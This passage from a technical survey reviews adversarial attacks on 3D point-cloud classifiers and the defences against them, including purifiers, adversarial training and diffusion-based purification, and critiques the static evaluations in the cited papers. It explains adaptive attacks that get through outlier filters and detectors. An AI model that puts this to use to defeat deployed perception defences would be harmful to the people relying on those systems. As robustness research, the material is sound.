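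With three substitutes, the attack had a 90.1% success rate against the five networks it had not used. This rate is somewhat inflated because step 4 discards every cloud that failed on the substitutes. Choosing among viewpoints also lets the attack exploit the networks' weakness to rotation, as Dai and Xiao acknowledge. But using several substitutes does not fully explain the result. When Dai and Xiao added the same improvements to AdvPC, its average transfer rate on the whole ShapeNet test set rose from 7.0% to only 33.8%.

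Comparing the two versions of 3DAdvDiff also helps with the question of unfamiliar data. Both use the same diffusion model, but the version with one substitute fooled DGCNN only 12.6% of the time and the hybrid-trained PointNet only 9.4%. Those networks evidently recognise most of the completed shapes, so the much higher rates with three substitutes must come largely from the attack. PointNet++ is again the exception, because even the version with one substitute fooled it 73.2% of the time. That is consistent with its trouble recognising AdvGCGAN's unattacked shapes.

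Dai and Xiao also let the model generate whole shapes without any fixed points. Average transfer for chairs rose from 19.0% to 26.8%, but quality fell. They measured this by running the generator twice from the same noise, with and without the attack, and comparing the two results. The Hausdorff distance between them was 0.80 for whole shapes and 0.098 for completed ones. AdvGCGAN's shapes have no unaltered counterpart for such a comparison, although the counterpart used here may itself be a poor chair.

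The diffusion attack took about 61 seconds per cloud, or 13.5 with a faster sampling method, which is hundreds of times slower than LG-GAN. It is slow because it computes gradients at every late step, searching for each shape separately as earlier attacks did.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model*, guide the diffusion process with a shape from another class instead of a substitute model's gradient. They compress that shape into a code, use the code to steer the denoising of a clean cloud, and limit how far the result may drift from the original. They report success rates of about 90% against networks including PointNet++ and CurveNet, and claim similar rates against common defences. But a chair steered towards a table's code may end up looking partly like a table, so this method needs human labels as much as AdvGCGAN does.

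Besides diffusion, current approaches to transfer include Tang and colleagues' attack on the spheres inside a shape, described earlier, which also relies on a trained decoder. They tested it on newer networks such as Point Transformer and Mamba3D, and against random deletion, outlier removal, DUP-Net, IF-Defense and adversarial training. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) reports better transfer than earlier attacks, but describes its success against adversarial training as "not high".

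Dai and Xiao used nearly the same five defences as Tang and colleagues. Neither set includes a diffusion model that cleans the input, although PointDP had introduced one in 2022. This omission matters most for attacks that use diffusion. A shape produced by one diffusion model may already resemble the natural shapes that another would produce, so the second model would change it little.

The purifier that Jung and colleagues proposed as a defense in 2026 learns from pairs of point clouds, one clean and the other an attacked version of it. A chair generated from noise has no clean version to pair with. Their main test covers eleven attacks, including AdvPC, but none of them generates a shape from scratch.

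## Filtering and repairing the input: from outlier removal to the purifiers of 2026

A defender can change the point cloud before it reaches the classifier and leave the classifier as it is. Naderi and Bajić call such defences data-focused, in contrast to model-focused ones, which retrain or redesign the network. Data-focused defences are practical because the same filter can work with any classifier. The simplest filters delete points, while the newest purifiers compute a correction for every point. Most of the evidence for these defences comes from static tests, which use adversarial examples made against the undefended network. Few have been tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind and are much harder to withstand.

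### Deleting points

Simple random sampling keeps only a random subset of the cloud's points. It helps because many attacks depend on the exact positions of a few points. In *DUP-Net*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018) varied the number of deleted points and found that accuracy on attacked shapes peaked at 65.1%, while accuracy on clean shapes fell steadily. The loss of clean accuracy depends on the network. When Jung and colleagues deleted 500 of 1,024 points, PointNet lost 1.5 percentage points and DGCNN lost 10.8, probably because removing half the points changes DGCNN's neighbourhoods.

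Statistical outlier removal chooses which points to delete. Robotics researchers developed it to clean up scanner data, and it has three steps:

1. For each point, compute the average distance *dᵢ* to its *k* nearest neighbours.
2. Compute the mean and the standard deviation σ of these distances over the whole cloud.
3. Keep only the points that satisfy

$$d_i<\bar d+\alpha\,\sigma .$$

The usual settings are *k* = 2 and α = 1.1. Suppose *dᵢ* averages 0.05 in a clean cloud, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The threshold is then 0.061. If the distances follow a bell curve, about 14% of the points exceed it, so the filter deletes some 140 of 1,024 points even without an attack. Losing that many points barely reduces PointNet's accuracy.

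If an attack pulls 24 points so far out that each has a *dᵢ* of 0.32, the mean rises to 0.056, the standard deviation to 0.042 and the threshold to about 0.10. The filter deletes all 24, but it now keeps a point with a *dᵢ* of 0.09, which it would have deleted from the clean cloud. A few extreme outliers can therefore keep the filter from deleting many moderate ones. Like the neighbour penalty of Tsai and colleagues, the filter also misses a patch of points that move together.

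### Putting points back: DUP-Net

Deleting points leaves gaps, which DUP-Net is designed to fill. It first removes outliers, then passes the remaining points through PU-Net, an upsampling network, and gives the resulting denser cloud to the classifier. PU-Net's training loss has one term that penalises points far from the true surface and another, the repulsion loss, that penalises points that crowd together. Because PU-Net learns from small patches of surface rather than whole objects, it needs little data. Zhou and colleagues trained one version on only 60 models from another collection, and it still worked on ModelNet40.

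In their tests on PointNet, the best version undid 83.8% of shifting attacks, 50.0% of attacks that added points and 9.0% of attacks that deleted 200 points. The upsampler adds only a few percentage points of accuracy. Wu, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *IF-Defense*, measured PointNet's robust accuracy under the L2 shifting attack at 82.8% with outlier removal alone and 84.6% with DUP-Net. When 200 points were deleted, the figures were 42.6% and 46.9%.

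DUP-Net also greatly reduces the accuracy of DGCNN, a common classifier, on clean objects. Wu and colleagues found that it fell from 91.5% to 53.5% on ModelNet40, and Jung and colleagues later got a similar result, 54.2%. The likely reason is that upsampling packs the points closer together. If it quadruples the density, DGCNN's 20 nearest neighbours cover about a quarter of the area they did in training.

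### Moving points onto an estimated surface: IF-Defense

IF-Defense keeps the points but moves them. It relies on an implicit function, a network that gives the probability that any position in space lies inside the object. The surface is where this probability crosses a chosen threshold τ, here 0.2. The network encodes the attacked cloud once as a code *z*. Because it was trained only on clean shapes, the resulting surface tends to be smooth and complete.

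The defence runs as follows:

1. Remove outliers.
2. Duplicate or discard points at random until the cloud has its normal size.
3. Compute the code *z* from the filtered cloud.
4. Move the points for 200 steps so as to minimise

$$\sum_i \mathrm{CE}\big(F(z,x_i),\,\tau\big)\;-\;\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\in \mathrm{kNN}(i)} \lVert x_i-x_j\rVert\,e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/h^2}.$$

*F* is the implicit function, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when *F* equals τ. A point that floats just outside a tabletop, where *F* is perhaps 0.05, therefore moves inwards until *F* reaches 0.2. The second term spreads the points out. With *h* = 0.03, the term for a single pair is lowest when the two points are *h*/√2, or about 0.021, apart, so it pushes closer points away from each other. This spreading undoes attacks that slide points along the surface, and it also moves the duplicates from step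 2 into gaps left by a deletion attack.

Wu and colleagues first tried something simpler, which was to build a solid mesh from the implicit function and sample new points from it. But implicit functions often miss thin parts. One chair lost its legs in the mesh, and PointNet classified it as a monitor. Moving the original points avoids this. Around a leg that the network has missed, *F* is close to zero everywhere and has almost no gradient, so the leg's points stay where they are. (The same property would leave a distant outlier in place, which is a good reason to filter first.)

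The gain over DUP-Net was largest for attacks that change the shape. With 200 points deleted, PointNet's robust accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 46.9% with DUP-Net. Under LG-GAN, the generator that bends the surface, the accuracies were 52.1% and 35.8%, but PointNet++ reached only 21.4% under the same attack. If an attack has bent the surface convincingly, the implicit function may reproduce the bend.

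### Filtering by frequency: PWAVEP

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PWAVEP*, start from signal processing. They link each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and treat each coordinate as a signal on the resulting graph. For the heights *h* of the points, the quantity

$$\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{linked}}(h_i-h_j)^2$$

measures roughness. Lifting a single point 0.03 above a level tabletop adds 20 × 0.03² = 0.018 over its 20 links, while lifting the whole tabletop by 0.03 adds nothing over the links inside it. Changes of the first kind have high frequency on the graph, and changes of the second kind have low frequency.

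Li and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed will prefer high frequencies. They added disturbances of equal total size in ten frequency bands and measured how much the point cloud changed. The Chamfer distance was about the same for every band, but the earth mover's distance fell as the frequency rose, so they look for damage in the high frequencies. A plain frequency filter would smooth the whole object, including its sharp edges. They instead use graph wavelets, which measure how much of each frequency is present around each point.

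PWAVEP then takes these steps:

1. Compute the wavelet coefficients of the suspect cloud.
2. Take the class that the classifier outputs as if it were correct, and compute how strongly the loss depends on each point's high-frequency coefficients. The loss also includes the size of the network's internal features.
3. Add a score for how unusual the point's distance to its neighbours is, and rank the points by the total.
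4. For the points ranked between the top 1% and the top 10%, set the most influential high-frequency coefficient to zero and rebuild the cloud from the coefficients.
5. Delete the top 1%.

For 1,024 points, this means deleting about 10 and smoothing about 92. The defence requires no training, but it does need the classifier's gradient. When Li and colleagues estimated the gradient from outputs alone, accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on average and by up to 19 on PointNet++.

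They tested five attacks designed to be hard to see. These are the robust accuracies for PointNet on ModelNet40:

| Defence | Eidos | GeoA3 | GSDA | HiT-ADV | Shape-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier removal | 75.5% | 62.3% | 69.4% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Plain low-pass filter | 82.4% | 70.6% | 78.1% | 60.1% | 68.4% |
| PWAVEP | 83.8% | 80.2% | 76.9% | 66.5% | 75.5% |

Clean accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. The plain low-pass filter, which Li and colleagues wrote as a baseline, does well enough to support their idea about frequency. The exception is HiT-ADV, which makes smooth, low-frequency shifts. It was the most successful of the five attacks against PWAVEP in seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset, so attackers can evidently hide a change without using high frequencies.

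### A learned correction for every point: APC

APC, short for Adversarial Point Counterattack, is a small network that outputs one shift for each point. Jung and colleagues presented it at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, in June 2026. If *x′* is the attacked cloud and *C* the network, the purified cloud is

$$\tilde x = x'+C(x').$$

After outlier removal, APC computes the shifts by describing each point together with its nearest neighbours. It then takes the maximum over all points to get a description of the whole shape, much as PointNet does, and combines the two descriptions. Three further layers turn the result into a shift along *x*, *y* and *z*.

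Jung and colleagues train APC on pairs of clean and attacked clouds while keeping the classifier's weights fixed. The loss penalizes wrong classifications, distance between the purified and clean points, and differences between the classifier's internal features for the purified and clean clouds. The attacked clouds are generated with the neighbour-penalty attack of Tsai and colleagues, HiT-ADV and the deletion of salient points.

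Training on more types of attack improved robustness. Versions trained on one attack averaged 86.2% against that attack but 74.8% against the others. With the total amount of training data held constant, average robust accuracy on PointNet rose from 75.5% with one attack to 82.2% with two and 84.7% with three.

It is less clear how far APC restores the original shape. It still reached 83.6% when trained only to make the classifier give the correct class, with no loss term for closeness to the clean points or features. Much of its effect may therefore come from pushing the classifier towards the right answer, as an adversarial perturbation pushes it towards a wrong one. APC's score of 79.4% against deletion fits this reading, since it cannot restore deleted points.

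An ordinary denoiser is a poor substitute. In the supplement to *APC*, Jung and colleagues tested PD-LTS, a point-cloud denoising network. It averaged 48.6% on PointNet, less than random sampling, and 7.3% against the neighbour-penalty attack.

### The comparison on CAD models

Jung and colleagues ran these defences (except PWAVEP) against the same eleven attacks. PointNet's average robust accuracy on ModelNet40, 6.0% without a defence, rose as follows:

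| Defence | Clean objects | Average, eleven attacks | The three attacks in APC's training | The other eight | Worst single attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 86.1% | 55.7% | 27.3% | 66.3% | 17.7% |
| Outlier removal | 86.3% | 65.8% | 40.2% | 75.4% | 16.7% |
| DUP-Net | 85.5% | 72.3% | 50.3% | 80.6% | 31.1% |
| IF-Defense | 84.8% | 80.6% | 74.1% | 83.0% | 58.3% |
| APC | 86.6% | 84.7% | 83.1% | 85.3% | 79.4% |

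(The two partial averages are calculated from the results for single attacks.)

APC leads IF-Defense by 4.1 percentage points overall. The lead is 9.0 points on the three attacks that APC was trained on and 2.3 points on the other eight, so more than half of the overall lead comes from attacks that only APC had seen in training. APC is still the best defence in the table on attacks it was not trained on. Its worst result is also far better than that of any other defence, though it comes from an attack APC was trained on.

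They differ more clearly in speed. APC purifies a cloud in 0.002 seconds, DUP-Net in 0.3 seconds, and IF-Defense, which runs 200 steps, in 3.2 seconds. IF-Defense is too slow for a system that has to react several times a second.

The older methods rely heavily on their simplest component, outlier removal. Without it as a first step, DUP-Net drops from 72.3% to 55.3% and IF-Defense from 80.6% to 77.9%, while APC loses less than a point. In the same comparison, two ways of retraining PointNet on adversarial examples reached 76.1% and 80.1%, and CausalPC, which combines the predictions for many altered copies of the input, reached 74.8%.

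A purifier is most useful if it also protects classifiers that it did not train with. In Jung and colleagues' table, an APC trained with PointNet gives PointNet++ 83.1% and DGCNN 81.5%, slightly more than IF-Defense does. An APC trained with PointNet++ or with DGCNN gives PointNet 77.2%, while IF-Defense gives it 80.6%. These last two cases are exceptions to the paper's claim that APC consistently beats the other input-level defences at this kind of transfer.

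Figures from different papers are hard to compare. Under HiT-ADV, outlier removal left PointNet with 16.7% accuracy in tests by Jung and colleagues but 59.6% in tests by Li and colleagues. The dataset, classifier and type of filter were the same, so the settings must account for the difference. Because neither 2026 paper includes the other's method, this discrepancy is a reason not to rank PWAVEP against APC.

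### The same defences on real scans

ScanObjectNN, the collection of objects cut out of indoor scans, changes the ranking. These are the results for PointNet, trained on scans, over the seven attacks that need only point coordinates:

| Defence | Clean scans | Average, seven attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 9.4% |
| Random sampling | 78.3% | 61.2% |
| Outlier removal | 79.7% | 69.4% |
| DUP-Net | 79.1% | 71.6% |
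| IF-Defense | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| APC | 80.6% | 76.1% |

IF-Defense, the best of the older methods on CAD models, is now worse than deleting half the points at random. It scores 43.3% on clean scans and 42.2% on attacked ones, so the damage comes from the repair itself rather than the attacks. Wu and colleagues trained their implicit function on ShapeNet and then on ModelNet40, so it learned what complete, noise-free objects look like. The defence moves the points of a scan, including noise and stray furniture, onto the surface of the CAD-like object that the network infers. The classifier was trained on scans and no longer recognises the result. On the hardest version of ScanObjectNN, IF-Defense scores about the same, 42.1%, but outlier removal drops to 60.0% and APC to 68.3%.

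Tests on ModelNet40 could not have revealed this, because its test objects come from the same kind of source as the data that shaped the defence. Restoring a clean surface there is the same as making the object look like a CAD model. IF-Defense lowers clean accuracy on ModelNet40 by 2.8 percentage points, which suggests that a defender could leave it switched on permanently. On scans, it lowers accuracy by 37 points even when there is no attack. DUP-Net avoids the problem on PointNet, probably because small patches of surface look more alike across CAD models and scans than whole objects do.

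APC did well on scans, but Jung and colleagues had retrained it on attacked scans, so the table does not show whether an APC trained on CAD models would work on sensor data. Retraining IF-Defense in the same way would make the comparison fairer, but it would be difficult because the defense's implicit function learns from complete surfaces, which a scan with holes does not provide. Li and colleagues tested PWAVEP only on ModelNet40 and ShapeNet. Sensor noise is also high-frequency, so a filter that targets high-frequency adversarial changes may behave quite differently on real scans.

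### Attacking through the filter

Zhou and colleagues listed non-differentiable outlier removal as an advantage of DUP-Net. Moving a point slightly usually doesn't change whether the filter keeps it, but at the threshold the decision flips abruptly. An attacker who tries to differentiate the rule itself therefore gets zero gradients.

Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, showed that this is little protection. The rule that decides which points to keep has no useful gradient, but the points that it keeps pass through unchanged. If a surviving point moves by 0.01, the filter's output moves by 0.01 too. The attacker can therefore treat the filter as a fixed mask for the length of one step:

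1. Run the real filter and note which points survive.
2. Send the survivors through the upsampler and the classifier, and compute the gradient at each of them.
3. Move the survivors along that gradient. The deleted points get no gradient from the classifier, so only the distance penalty acts on them, and it pulls them back towards their original positions.
4. Run the filter again on the new cloud and repeat.

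Suppose the threshold is 0.10, a point has an average neighbour distance of 0.09, and the gradient points further out. If the next step raises that distance to 0.105, the filter deletes the point, so it no longer affects the classifier and the search has to progress by moving other points. After hundreds of steps, the remaining changes are ones that pass the filter. The mask is only an approximation, since moving a point also changes its neighbours' distances and the threshold, but recomputing the mask at each step keeps the error small. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used a similar method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, to break image defences in 2018. It computes the output with the real defence and the gradient with a differentiable stand-in.

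Sun and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 250 objects, using the code that Zhou and colleagues had published. The results are robust accuracies:

| Attack made against | PointNet alone | PointNet with upsampler | PointNet with DUP-Net | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| PointNet and the upsampler | 2.3% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| All of DUP-Net | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.62 |

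In the top row, which is the static test from the original paper, DUP-Net appears nearly as good as an unattacked PointNet. In the bottom row, the same kind of attack succeeds every time. In the middle row, an attacker who accounted for the upsampler but ignored the outlier filter still failed on three-quarters of the objects, so almost all of the apparent protection came from the missing gradient.

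DUP-Net more than doubled the average distance the attack needed. Sun and colleagues write that people can hardly tell the two sets of adversarial shapes apart, but they support this with pictures, not a test on viewers.

A plain gradient attack, not adapted to the filter, also worked. With changes limited to 0.01 per coordinate, it reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4%. Jung and colleagues report 84.5% for DUP-Net under an attack with the same name, projected gradient descent. Different limits probably explain the contradiction. Sun and colleagues limited each coordinate separately, so nearly every point moved a little and none stood out enough for the filter to delete. The supplement to *APC* gives a limit of 0.5 without naming the measure. If it limits the total L2 distance, as in the attack by Liu and colleagues that Jung and colleagues cite, the attack would leave stray points that the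 filter could remove. Even a static test can therefore overstate a defence's robustness if the attack happens to produce what the defence removes.

### Turning a detector against its owner

Sun and colleagues also attacked GvG-PointNet++, which Dong and colleagues had published earlier in 2020. This network builds the filter into the classifier. PointNet++ summarises an object in 128 local features. For each feature, the modified network also computes a "gather vector", which should point from that part of the object to the object's centre. If the vector misses the centre by more than 0.08, the network treats the part as tampered with and discards its feature.

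Dong and colleagues had tested this with an attack designed only to raise the classification loss. Sun and colleagues tried two alternatives. One raises the classification loss while keeping the gather vectors accurate, so that the network discards fewer of the altered features. The other ignores the classification and corrupts as many gather vectors as possible, so that the network discards features until too few remain to recognise anything.

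With a limit of 0.05 per coordinate, robust accuracy was 5.4% under the original attack, 2.2% under the attack that preserves the vectors, and 0.0% under the attack that spoils them. The claim of 100% success in the paper's abstract holds for limits of this size. At 0.01, robust accuracy was 17.9% under the most effective attack. When Sun and colleagues limited the L2 distance instead, it was between 2.1% and 8.5% under the two adaptive attacks. The attack that spoils the vectors works best when every point may move a little, because it has to disturb many parts of the object at once.

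### What the 2026 purifiers have been tested against

In their main tests, Jung and colleagues make each adversarial example against the undefended classifier and then pass it to APC. They call these white-box, untargeted attacks "the most challenging scenario to defend", but that is true only if the attacker knows the classifier and nothing else. The supplement adds more experiments, including tests on two harder versions of ScanObjectNN and further transfers between classifiers, but no attack that takes APC into account.

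The 84.7% is therefore the same kind of evidence as the 84.5% that DUP-Net scored before Sun and colleagues attacked the whole pipeline. An adaptive attack would not necessarily reduce APC's score to zero too, but it would be easier to write than the one on DUP-Net. APC's layers, its maximum over the points and its final addition are all differentiable, and the attacker can hold the choice of neighbours fixed for one step. Only the outlier filter in front needs the mask. Jung and colleagues' training does not cover such an attack either, because its examples target the fixed classifier without APC.

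The same is true of PWAVEP. Li and colleagues give their attacker full access to the classifier and the dataset, but in none of their experiments does the attacker know the purifier. The appendices vary the defence's settings but not the attack. In principle the mask applies here too. Once the attacker fixes the graph, the list of deleted points and the list of smoothed coefficients, the purified coordinates are a linear function of the input, so the gradient is easy to compute. An attacker could also avoid high frequencies, as HiT-ADV largely does, although it was not designed against PWAVEP.

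Static results still matter against an attacker who does not know a purifier is in place, such as someone who reuses adversarial examples made for a public copy of PointNet. The robustness of both methods against anyone who has read the papers is unknown. Testing it would take little computing. One pass through APC takes 0.002 seconds, so running the purifier in a 200-step attack would take about 0.4 seconds per object, plus the time for the gradients. Sun later led the work on PointDP, which also tested IF-Defense against stronger attacks.

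## Adversarial training and diffusion models under stronger tests

Unlike a purifier, adversarial training changes the classifier's weights, by training them on attacked examples. In the form that Madry and colleagues gave it for images in 2017, it looks for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big].$$

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ in the permitted set *S* that most raises the training loss *L* for a cloud *x* with correct class *y*. In the outer problem, the defender looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

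Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so an attack has to approximate it:

1. Take a batch of clean clouds.
2. Attack them with a few steps of projected gradient descent, using the current weights.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the attacked clouds.
4. Take the next batch and make new attacks, because the weights have changed.

With seven attack steps, each update needs about eight times as many gradient computations as ordinary training. If the attack in step 2 misses the most harmful perturbations, the network never trains on them, and a test with the same kind of attack will miss them too.

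### Pooling and DeepSym

The adaptive attack on DUP-Net came from a 2020 study in which Sun and colleagues also examined adversarial training. They trained PointNet with seven attack steps and a limit of 0.05 on each coordinate, then tested it with 200 steps. Between runs they changed only the pooling:

| Pooling | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Maximum (the original) | 80.5% | 16.1% |
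| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| Learned attention, best of three | 73.9% | 25.4% |
| FSPool (sorted) | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| SoftPool (sorted) | 79.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSym (sorted) | 82.7% | 33.6% |

Median pooling fails at step 2 because the loss rises so slowly under attack that seven attack iterations don't produce strong examples to train on. Max pooling fails at step 3 because each feature sends its gradient back to a single point, and the other 1,023 contribute nothing to the update. With sum pooling, every point contributes, but with equal weight, which makes it harder to tell shapes apart.

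Sorting avoids both problems. In the four-point example from the start of this report, the first feature has values 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Sorted in descending order, they are 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, whatever order the file lists the points in. Max pooling is equivalent to giving these values weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would give a weighted sum of 0.56. If an attacker lowers the largest value by 0.1, the maximum falls by 0.1 but the weighted sum falls by only 0.04. With these weights, every point also receives some gradient during training.

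DeepSym replaces the fixed weights with a small network of five layers:

$$g_j=\mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{sort}_{\downarrow}(f_{1j},\dots,f_{nj})\big).$$

Here *f_ij* is feature *j* of point *i*, and the same small network handles every feature. An extra linear layer comes before the sort because the usual activation function sets about half the values to zero, and sorting many ties is unstable. DeepSym raises the time per object from 2.2 to 3.1 milliseconds and doubles memory use.

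Training with 20 attack steps instead of seven raised DeepSym's robust accuracy substantially, to 47.0%, but barely improved max pooling, which scored 28.5 percentage points lower with the same training.

The size of that gap depends on the training recipe. These runs used randomly rotated objects, which makes the task harder. Without rotation, the other kinds of pooling improved and DeepSym's lead shrank to 13.6 points. A year later, an ordinary PointNet with max pooling reached 33.6% after seven-step training under the same limit. Removing its two alignment networks and changing the learning rate raised that to 37.9%. Sorted pooling does seem to help, but much of the 28.5-point gap comes from a weak baseline.

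### Learning a second task first

The higher baseline comes from a 2021 study by Sun, Cao and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions*. In self-supervised learning, a network practises on a task whose answers come from the data itself, so nobody has to label anything. The study used three such tasks:

- Rotation: turn an object by one of several fixed angles and predict which one.
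- Jigsaw: cut the space into 27 or 64 small cubes, shuffle them, and predict which cube each point came from.
- Autoencoding: compress the cloud into a code and rebuild it.

The networks first learned one of these tasks and then went through adversarial training on object classes. Besides PointNet and DGCNN, the study included PCT, the Point Cloud Transformer, in which every point's features can draw on those of every other point. These are the robust accuracies on ModelNet40 under a 200-step attack:

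| Network | Adversarial training only | Best single task first | Best combination of three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 37.9% | 52.1% | 53.5% |
| DGCNN | 62.0% | 67.4% | 69.4% |
| PCT | 49.1% | 51.3% | 57.9% |

The jigsaw gave the best single result for all three. Learning both tasks together worked less well and lowered PCT's robust accuracy to between 41% and 49%. All the figures were lower on the real scans of ScanObjectNN, where DGCNN rose from 30.9% to 41.3%.

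Sun and colleagues concluded that local features make a network robust. DGCNN, which compares each point with its neighbours, did best, and the jigsaw task makes a network learn what small pieces of a surface look like. They argued that sound local features stop a shifted point from affecting the final answer.

They also tried attacks that the training had not included: a version of AutoAttack, a gradient attack that adjusts its own step size, and two other gradient attacks. Another test used adversarial examples made against copies of the same network trained from other random seeds. The pre-trained networks stayed ahead in all these tests. But every attack computed gradients through the same kind of network, so if those gradients were misleading, none of the tests would have revealed it.

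### Training on several attacks at once

A network trained on shifted points may still fail when an attacker deletes points. Ji, Wang and colleagues therefore proposed hybrid training in their 2023 paper *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*. They split the training objects of each class into three equal parts. They added 200 adversarial points to each object in the first part, deleted 300 influential points from each object in the second, and shifted the points in the third. They then trained the network on both the altered and the clean objects.

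The reported average of 83.45% is for hybrid training combined with outlier removal and the surface repair used in IF-Defense. These are the averages over eight networks and eleven attacks:

| Defence | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 67.06% |
| Outlier removal | 75.19% |
| IF-Defense | 78.4% |
| Hybrid training | 79.35% |
| Hybrid training, outlier removal and surface repair | 83.45% |

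The test was mild, since accuracy averaged 67% even without any defence. Ji and colleagues made every adversarial example against a separate PointNet, assuming the attacker knows neither the victim's weights nor the defence. Many attacks barely transfer between models in this setting. Undefended PointNet++ still classified 88.17% of objects correctly under the L2 attack of Xiang and colleagues, which reduces its accuracy to almost zero when aimed at it directly. The assumption is realistic for some attackers, but better transfer attacks exist, such as 3DAdvDiff, which later fooled a hybrid-trained PointNet almost every time.

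Hybrid training's lead over IF-Defense is also doubtful. For four of the eight networks, the results table gives both defences the same accuracy, to two decimals, under two of the attacks, which looks like a copying error. With hybrid training, these four networks score only between 39% and 54% under projected gradient descent, although the training includes that attack and hybrid-trained DGCNN scores 81.4%. Three of the four scores are within one point of the same network's score with IF-Defense.

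### When the gradient misleads

*PointDP* (Sun et al., 2022) tested adversarially trained networks with attacks that need no gradient. Such attacks can work even when a network has "obfuscated gradients", which fail to lead an attacker to harmful changes that exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had shown in 2018 that many image defences worked only because their gradients were obfuscated.

A list of nearest neighbours can produce the effect. Suppose "chair" leads "table" by 0.5 and the attacker may move one point by up to 0.05. According to the gradient, moving the point left lowers the lead by at most 0.1, and moving it right raises the lead. But once the point has moved 0.03 to the right, another point replaces one of its 20 neighbours, and the lead drops by 0.6. The gradient at the starting position does not reflect this drop because it treats the neighbour list as fixed. A gradient attack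 therefore moves the point left and fails, while an attacker who tries moving it 0.04 in both directions succeeds.

SPSA, one of the two black-box attacks in the study, works much like that. It nudges all the coordinates at once in a random direction *v*, looks at the outputs on both sides, and estimates the gradient as

$$\hat g=\frac{L(x+cv)-L(x-cv)}{2c}\,v,$$

where each entry of *v* is +1 or −1 and *c* is a small step. Averaged over many random directions, the estimate reflects what the network does over a distance *c*, jumps included. The other attack, Nattack, learns a whole distribution of perturbations from which random draws tend to fool the network.

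These are the accuracies of the adversarially trained networks, with a limit of 0.05 per coordinate:

| Attack | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 90.6% | 89.7% |
| Projected gradient (white-box) | 52.1% | 67.4% | 51.3% |
| AutoAttack (white-box) | 40.5% | 56.4% | 47.2% |
| SPSA (black-box) | 56.7% | 7.8% | 11.4% |
| Nattack (black-box) | 55.1% | 5.4% | 6.5% |

On DGCNN and PCT, average robust accuracy was 55.6% under white-box attacks and 7.8% under black-box attacks. White-box attackers know more about the network and should do better, so their attacks must be missing weaknesses that the black-box attacks find. PointNet, which has no neighbour lists, does not show this reversal, so the paper's summary that black-box attacks cut adversarially trained models to about 10% holds for two of the three networks.

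Neighbour lists cannot be the whole explanation, because white-box attacks left an ordinary DGCNN with only about 3% robust accuracy in the 2021 study. The training probably makes the problem worse, because it favours any weights that defeat the attack in step 2, whether they make the network robust or only make the gradient misleading.

### Which training results this puts in doubt

The projected-gradient row in the table matches the best single-task results of the 2021 study to the decimal, so the tested networks are apparently the ones first trained on a self-supervised task, though their clean accuracies differ slightly from the earlier ones. The 2021 figures for DGCNN, PCT and the combinations built from them are now weak evidence of robustness. The argument about local features also loses its main support, since DGCNN does far worse than PointNet against attacks that don't rely on gradients.

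The evidence that pre-training improves PointNet is stronger, but the 52.1% estimate was too high, since AutoAttack lowers it to 40.5%. DeepSym's advantage on PointNet also seems real. In 2020, Sun and colleagues tested it against three black-box attacks with up to 2,000 queries per object, and it classified 72% to 73% correctly, compared with 52.5% under an iterative gradient attack. DeepSym's 47.0% comes from projected gradient descent alone, so AutoAttack might lower it too.

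For networks that use neighbourhoods, it is still unknown whether an attacker who queries the victim directly would do better against hybrid training, because Ji and colleagues tested it only with examples made on another network. PointNet++ and CurveNet are hard to train adversarially because they pick their subset of points from a random start, so the subset can change from one step to the next even if the perturbation stays the same. According to *PointDP*, the training then either fails to converge or fits one random seed.

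### Purifying with a diffusion model

Sun and colleagues instead proposed a purifier, adapted from a defence for photographs that Nie and colleagues published earlier in 2022. The purifier uses a diffusion model that starts from the suspect cloud rather than pure noise.

Let β*ₜ* be the small amount of noise that belongs to step *t*, let α*ₜ* = 1 − β*ₜ*, and let ᾱ*ₜ* be the product of all the α values up to step *t*. PointDP then works as follows:

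1. An encoder *e* compresses the suspect cloud *x* into a shape code, *z* = *e*(*x*).
2. The defence adds the noise of the first *t\** steps in one go:

$$x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

3. A network ε_θ estimates the noise in the cloud, with the help of the shape code, and the defence removes a little of it:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,z)\Big)+\sqrt{\beta_t}\;\xi .$$

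The last term is a small dose of fresh random noise.

4. Step 3 repeats until *t* reaches zero, and the result goes to the classifier.

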